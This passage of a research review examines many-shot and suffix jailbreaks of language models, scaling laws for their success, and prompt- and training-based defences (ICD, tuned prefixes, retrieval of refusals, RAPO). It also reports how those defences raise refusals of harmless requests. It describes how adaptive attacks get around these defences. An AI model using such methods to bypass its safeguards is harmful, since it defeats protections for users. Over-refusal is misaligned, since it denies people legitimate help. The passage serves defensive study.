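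The assumption that each component ignores the earlier conversation is the most likely to be wrong. It implies that ten copies of one demonstration provide as much evidence as ten different ones, although the second copy adds nothing new. Different demonstrations also overlap, so later ones should add less. Their effect also depends on the subject. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that whether demonstrations on other topics carried over to a request depended on which topics the prompt covered. A fixed Δ per demonstration cannot account for that.

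### Power laws and Bayesian laws

Anil and colleagues used far longer prompts, with up to several hundred demonstrations, and fitted a different curve to the results:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which falls towards zero as the probability of that answer approaches 1. The exponent α sets how quickly the model learns the behaviour. If α is 0.5 and $K$ is zero, halving the left side takes four times as many demonstrations. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on ordinary tasks such as trivia, which suggests that the attack relies on the model's general ability to learn from examples. It could be difficult to remove the weakness without harming that ability.

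They then tracked how the curve changed during safety training. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised $C$, so a harmful answer started out less likely, but neither lowered α. The result was the same when the training included harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations. This supports Wei and colleagues' central claim that training makes the behaviour rarer but context can still restore it.

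The two accounts differ on how many more demonstrations an attacker needs after the training. With a fixed Δ, a smaller λ adds a few. Under the power law, a larger $C$ multiplies the number, so if α is 0.5, doubling $C$ quadruples it. The attack could then need a longer prompt than the system accepts. Anil and colleagues say this might be enough to protect models with short context windows, but they doubt the protection will last, because combining the attack with other jailbreaks can lower $C$ again.

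They also judge that standard training copes with the short version of the attack, which seems to contradict the 81% result on GPT-4. The measurements are compatible, since five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0 and hardly any on GPT-4. The disagreement is over whether twenty demonstrations still count as short.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, proposed a law that is close to the mixture model but has parameters that one can fit to data:

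$$p_n = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn}}$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability of the demonstrated behaviour after $n$ demonstrations. The starting weight $\rho_+$ corresponds to λ, and $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities that the two components give to the behaviour. $K$, which is unrelated to the $K$ in the power law, measures how much evidence one demonstration provides. Each demonstration raises the log-odds between the components by $K\ln(P_+/P_-)$, which corresponds to Δ. Since $P_+$ can be less than 1, the law also allows $p_n$ to level off below 1.

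Arora and colleagues compared this Bayesian law with two power laws and a logistic curve on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the simple power law, with the Bayesian law at 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian law best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models learn in a Bayesian way.

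They compared the parameters fitted to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the stage that includes safety training. Tuning lowered λ, the starting weight on harmful behaviour, but with enough demonstrations the weight still rose to nearly 1. In the small artificial models, however, heavier fine-tuning also reduced the probabilities within the unwanted component, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to achieve this. If training lowers only λ, that may therefore reflect how much training developers do rather than a limit on what training can achieve.

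Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from the same reasoning and reach a straight line in log-odds. They then discount later evidence, so that the log-odds after $N$ demonstrations are

$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting value and γ the strength of the evidence. If α is above zero, each further demonstration adds less, and no fixed Δ can hold for every $k$. The difference in cost is large. With α at 0.5 and γ at 1, a model that starts at λ = 0.001 reaches even odds after 48 demonstrations, compared with 7 if each one adds 1. If λ is one in a million, the numbers are 191 and 14.

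Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about personality, such as whether the model agrees with a psychopathic statement, so they could read the probability of each answer directly without judging a reply. The predictions correlated closely with the behaviour of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, at 0.98 on held-out data for Llama 3.1 8B. But they took the discount from earlier observations of power laws and fitted α to the data, so the theory doesn't explain why evidence should count for less. They also fitted averages over many questions, and averaging alone can make a straight line look like a slowdown, as in the example of the two groups of requests. Fitting each question separately would show whether the slowdown is real.

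### Newer models

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a long-prompt version of the attack on o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason before they answer, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. The attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of harmful requests, and on up to 25% when the researchers reworded the requests. Letting the models reason for longer did not clearly help. The researchers attributed this to ambiguous cases, in which it was hard to say whether a reply broke the rules.

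On arithmetic problems, where success is easy to define, they gave the models demonstrations of wrong answers. More demonstrations made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of them, its success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time grew. The mixture model doesn't account for this effect because it goes straight from the demonstrations to the answer. A reasoning model first writes text of its own, which might shift the weight back towards $P_S$.

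The o1 models are now two years old, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger safeguards have since pushed attackers towards increasingly complex jailbreaks. The 81% success rate against GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to how often a plain list of demonstrations would work against a leading model today.

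## Whether demonstrations and tuned prompts protect a model

If examples of compliance weaken a model's refusals, examples of refusal should strengthen them. A chatbot's developer controls the text around each user's message and can add such examples without retraining the model. Wei and colleagues put the extra computation at no more than 2%. The method also works on closed models such as GPT-4, whose weights outsiders can't change. It can't protect a model with public weights from someone who runs their own copy, because that person can leave the examples out.

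### Fixed refusals

To use the In-Context Defense (ICD), a developer writes refusals to one or two harmful requests and places these exchanges before every user's message. Each message then continues a conversation in which the assistant has already refused something harmful.

On Vicuna, two such exchanges cut the success rate of transferred GCG suffixes from 60% to 4%. The attacker had found these suffixes in advance and reused them unchanged. The exchanges helped much less against PAIR, cutting its success rate from 59% to 48%. PAIR adapts its wording to the model's replies, so it can find a way around the refusals.

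### A prefix trained against an attacker

Prompt Adversarial Tuning, which Mo and colleagues presented at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, replaces the handwritten refusals with a 15-token prefix found by computer search. It applies adversarial training to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The search starts with 25 harmful requests. It puts the defending prefix before each request and an attacking suffix of 20 tokens after it. In each of 100 rounds, it first swaps tokens in the suffix to make a compliant answer more likely, then swaps tokens in the prefix to make a refusal more likely. A prefix that made the model refuse everything would do well on this measure alone, so the second step also uses ordinary questions with their normal answers. If $d$ is the prefix and $a$ the current suffix, the defence objective is

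$$\min_{d}\; \alpha\,\big[-\log p(\text{normal answer} \mid d,\ \text{ordinary question})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\big[-\log p(\text{refusal} \mid d,\ \text{harmful request},\ a)\big]$$

The factor α sets how much weight the search gives to usefulness. Suppose a new prefix raises the probability of the refusal from 10% to 90%. With α at 0.5, the new prefix scores better unless it cuts the probability of the normal answer by more than a factor of nine. With α at 0.8, that limit drops to a factor of about 1.7. Mo and colleagues found that a lower α made the model more robust but less useful, much like the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classifiers.

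The attacker in this training is weaker than the one in adversarial training on images, because a single suffix has to work for all 25 requests, while PGD makes a new attack for every image.

Mo and colleagues tested the tuned prefix on Vicuna against five attacks, including PAIR and the In-Context Attack. The average success rate was 70.8% with no defence, 16.8% with ICD and 1.8% with the tuned prefix. On Llama-2-7B, which was harder to attack even without a defence, the choice of defence hardly mattered. The tuned prefix cut the average from 32.6% to 0.8%, ICD to 1.2%, and a plain instruction to put safety first to 1.4%.

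A prefix tuned on two Vicuna models also cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 34% to 2%. ICD cut it to 7%.

### Refusals chosen for each request

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), with Yisen Wang as corresponding author, presents Safety Context Retrieval. The system stores about 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. A separate model turns each stored request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a user sends a message, the system turns it into a vector too, finds the most similar stored requests and adds up to four of them, with their refusals, to the prompt.

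When developers discover a new jailbreak, they apply it to some harmful requests, pair the results with refusals and add the pairs to the store. They don't need to change the model. For two of the three attacks that Chen and colleagues tried, adding 8 to 16 of these pairs was enough for the system to retrieve matching examples almost every time.

In a preliminary study, four matching examples brought the average success rate of new attacks below 10%. The full system, with 100 examples of each attack added to the store, did worse on one of the attacks. The table gives averages over Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

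| Attack | No defence | ICD | Safety Context Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | 58% | 20% | 10% |
| Skeleton Key | 53% | 41% | 20% |

These attacks are new only in that the original store didn't cover them. The test measures how well the defence works after someone has identified the attack and added examples, so it doesn't show whether the defence would stop the first attempts at a new jailbreak. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system may struggle with attacks unlike anything in the store. They didn't test an attack on the retrieval step.

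### Do fixed refusals cover new attacks?

The retrieval paper uses Skeleton Key to argue that fixed refusals generalize poorly. ICD lowered that attack's average success rate only from 53.4% to 40.6%, and on Qwen the rate rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. Refusals written for ReNeLLM did no better, with a Skeleton Key success rate of 42.5%, which suggests that the examples have to match the attack. But ICD did much better against the other two attacks, as the table shows, so fixed refusals do cover some new attacks, though a developer can't easily tell in advance which ones.

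The same experiments suggest that, on these models, a couple of fixed refusals may protect little better than a written instruction. Chen and colleagues also tested Self-Reminder, which instructs the model to be safe but gives no examples. Attack success rates under Self-Reminder were close to those under ICD for most attacks. PAIR succeeded 21.9% of the time under Self-Reminder and 21.5% under ICD, and Skeleton Key succeeded 39.5% of the time under Self-Reminder and about 41% under ICD. ICD was clearly better only against ReNeLLM, which succeeded 30% of the time under Self-Reminder and 20% under ICD.

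Safety Context Retrieval wraps its examples in an instruction of this kind, so some of its benefit could come from the wording. The instruction is unlikely to explain most of the benefit, since Skeleton Key succeeded almost twice as often against Self-Reminder as against Safety Context Retrieval. Testing the same instruction with four randomly chosen refusals would separate the two effects.

### Must a defence survive an adaptive attack?

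Wei and colleagues also ran suffix searches with ICD in place. These adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 4% for ready-made suffixes, so most of ICD's apparent protection on that model depended on the attacker not adapting. ICD still helped on average across the models tested, where the success rate was 40% with the defence and 65% without it.

The tuned prefix also became less effective when the attacker knew the model's weights and the defence. Four attacks then succeeded 18% to 37% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 1% to 5% when the prefix was secret, and 9% to 15% of the time on Llama-2. These rates are well below those without a defence, which ranged from 55% to 92% on Vicuna and from 20% to 60% on Llama-2.

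Mo and colleagues argue that such tests set too high a standard. They call robustness to an attacker with full access "an ideal goal rather than a practical one". A company that serves a model can hide its weights, monitor its inputs and outputs, and alter prompts before they reach the model. On this view, researchers should test defences against attackers who lack full access.

Wei also co-authored the main reply, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tested several defended models with a stronger attack that had full access to them. With either ICD or the tuned prefix, the models refused almost nothing. The team identified refusals only by stock phrases, so some of the replies not counted as refusals may have been harmless.

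Chen and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, give two reasons for testing the worst case. A defence that holds against every attacker of a given kind will also hold against attacks of that kind that nobody has invented yet. Worst-case tests also reveal something about the model itself, regardless of how strong any particular attack is. But the team concedes that its results don't make the defences useless, because real attackers usually know less than the worst case assumes.

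Mo and colleagues have a point about closed services, where an attacker can't compute gradients through the model, but an attacker can adapt without the weights. PAIR uses only the model's replies, and its success rate against the tuned prefix on Vicuna still rose from 1% to 21% in the adaptive test. The near-zero rates are therefore a fair estimate of protection against people who copy known jailbreaks, but they overstate protection against people who keep attacking the defended system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, supports a similar view. Its adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published defences, including several that work through the prompt.

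### Refusals against harmful demonstrations

An attacker can also counter the developer's examples of refusal with examples of compliance. In the mixture theory, the two kinds of example count as evidence in opposite directions. If they carry equal weight, two refusals and ten harmful answers leave a net count of eight in favor of harmful answers.

In Wei and colleagues' test on Vicuna, the attack still succeeded 56% of the time with that combination. Linear interpolation in log-odds between Vicuna's results for five and ten harmful demonstrations without refusals gives a success rate of about 74% for eight demonstrations and 56% for about six. Each refusal therefore cancelled roughly two harmful demonstrations. The theory allows for this because it doesn't require the two kinds of answer to carry equal weight.

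An attacker can include more demonstrations than a developer, because the developer has to send the refusals with every message, while the attacker can fill the rest of the context window once. Even so, a few refusals can help. In the retrieval paper's tests with 50 harmful demonstrations on its three newer models, four retrieved refusals cut the average attack success rate from 45.4% to 7.4%, and ICD cut it to 20.3%. If every harmful demonstration counted equally, four refusals could hardly have made a difference against fifty. The result makes more sense if later demonstrations add little, as the success rates on Vicuna and GPT-4 also suggested.

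### The cost in usefulness

Wei and colleagues reported that ICD did not harm GPT-4's performance on ordinary tasks. But Mo and colleagues found a large loss on MT-bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10.

| Model | No defence | ICD | Tuned prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.55 | 6.43 | 6.68 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.75 | 5.98 | 6.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.39 | 5.61 | 8.06 |
| GPT-4 | 9.32 | 6.67 | 8.77 |

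GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell from 78.8 to 70.5 with ICD, but only to 77.3 with the tuned prefix. Oddly, the strongest models lost the most, while an example or two of refusal barely changed Vicuna's score. The wording of the refusals might matter, but the two papers' results conflict, and settling whether ICD harms GPT-4 would take an independent test. The tuned prefix has an advantage here because its training rewards normal answers to ordinary questions.

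With Safety Context Retrieval, the average MMLU score stayed at 63.3, and the average on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 70.3 to 69.1. Results on HumanEval, a programming test, were erratic, with Llama-3.1 dropping about four points and Qwen gaining almost twelve.

The most likely side effect of showing a model refusals is that it starts refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. None of these benchmarks measures this, so a model could keep its MMLU score and still become more irritating to use.

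Retrieval also takes more time and memory than the other two defences. On MMLU, total running time rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, and the retrieval model needed 29 gigabytes of extra memory. Retrieval itself took only 13.3 of the added seconds, and generating answers with the longer prompt took the rest. Four fixed demonstrations can therefore also add well over 2% to running time when the task is short.

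### Moving the defence into training

Example refusals in the prompt may work particularly badly for reasoning models. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, a separate team at Peking University, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), added three example refusals to two safety instructions and tested them against six jailbreaks. One instruction described the assistant's role and the other its task. For four models that answered without reasoning first, the refusals raised the share of safe replies by about two percentage points on average with the role instruction and lowered it by about seven with the task instruction. For Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, they lowered it by 13 and 16 points.

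Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce instructions that assign the model a role but distract it from instructions that describe a task. They tried only one wording of each instruction, so the difference could come from the wording rather than the type of instruction. Still, the reasoning-mode result is a reason not to assume that more refusals always help.

Wei's more recent work trains the model to produce its own safety context. In *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Yisen Wang did not co-author, a reasoning model's thoughts serve the same purpose as the demonstrations in ICD. If the model writes a sentence such as "this request asks for something dangerous", it is then more likely to refuse.

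A theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on how much of this reasoning a model needs. It treats a prompt as an average of $k+1$ ideas, one harmful and the rest harmless. The harmful idea makes up only $1/(k+1)$ of the prompt, so each thought that identifies it has less influence on the final decision as $k$ grows. The number of safety-related thoughts must therefore grow at least in proportion to $k$. Going from one harmless idea to nine reduces the harmful share from a half to a tenth, so the model would need about five times as many safety-related thoughts.

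Measurements on a small Qwen3 model are consistent with this. With the simplest jailbreaks in one benchmark, safety made up 55% of the reasoning when the model refused and 27% when it complied. With the most complex ones, the shares fell to 25% and 6%, and the attack success rate rose from 9% to 58%. The causation might run the other way, though, since a model already about to refuse would naturally write more about safety.

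Risk-Aware Preference Optimization (RAPO) first fine-tunes the model to begin its reasoning with a paragraph about safety. Reinforcement learning then uses two rewards. The first, from −1 to 1, depends on whether that paragraph is detailed enough for the request's complexity without being excessive. The second is 1 if the model refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. The original model, given suitable instructions, judges both.

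On WildJailbreak, a collection of complex jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 62.3% to 7.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 68.7% to 5.6% for a small DeepSeek model. Some of the training prompts came from the same project as WildJailbreak, so these results may overstate the protection. But the rates also fell on SorryBench, a different benchmark, from 16.6% to 2.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 31.2% to 5.7% for the DeepSeek model.

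Rewarding the final answer improved safety more than rewarding safety reasoning did, although the theory gives the amount of safety reasoning the central role. With fine-tuning alone, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 36.1% of the time on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Adding only the reward for safety reasoning lowered the rate to 34.4%, adding only the reward for the answer lowered it to 22.3%, and adding both lowered it to 15.8%. The reasoning reward seems to help mainly when the model is also rewarded for its answer.

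Wei and colleagues checked for unnecessary refusals using XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. Qwen3-8B answered 99.2% of them before training and 90.4% afterwards, so its refusals rose from about one in a hundred to about one in ten.

PAIR and TAP still succeeded against the trained models 14% to 19% of the time. Those tests used the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the attacking model, and a stronger one would probably succeed more often.
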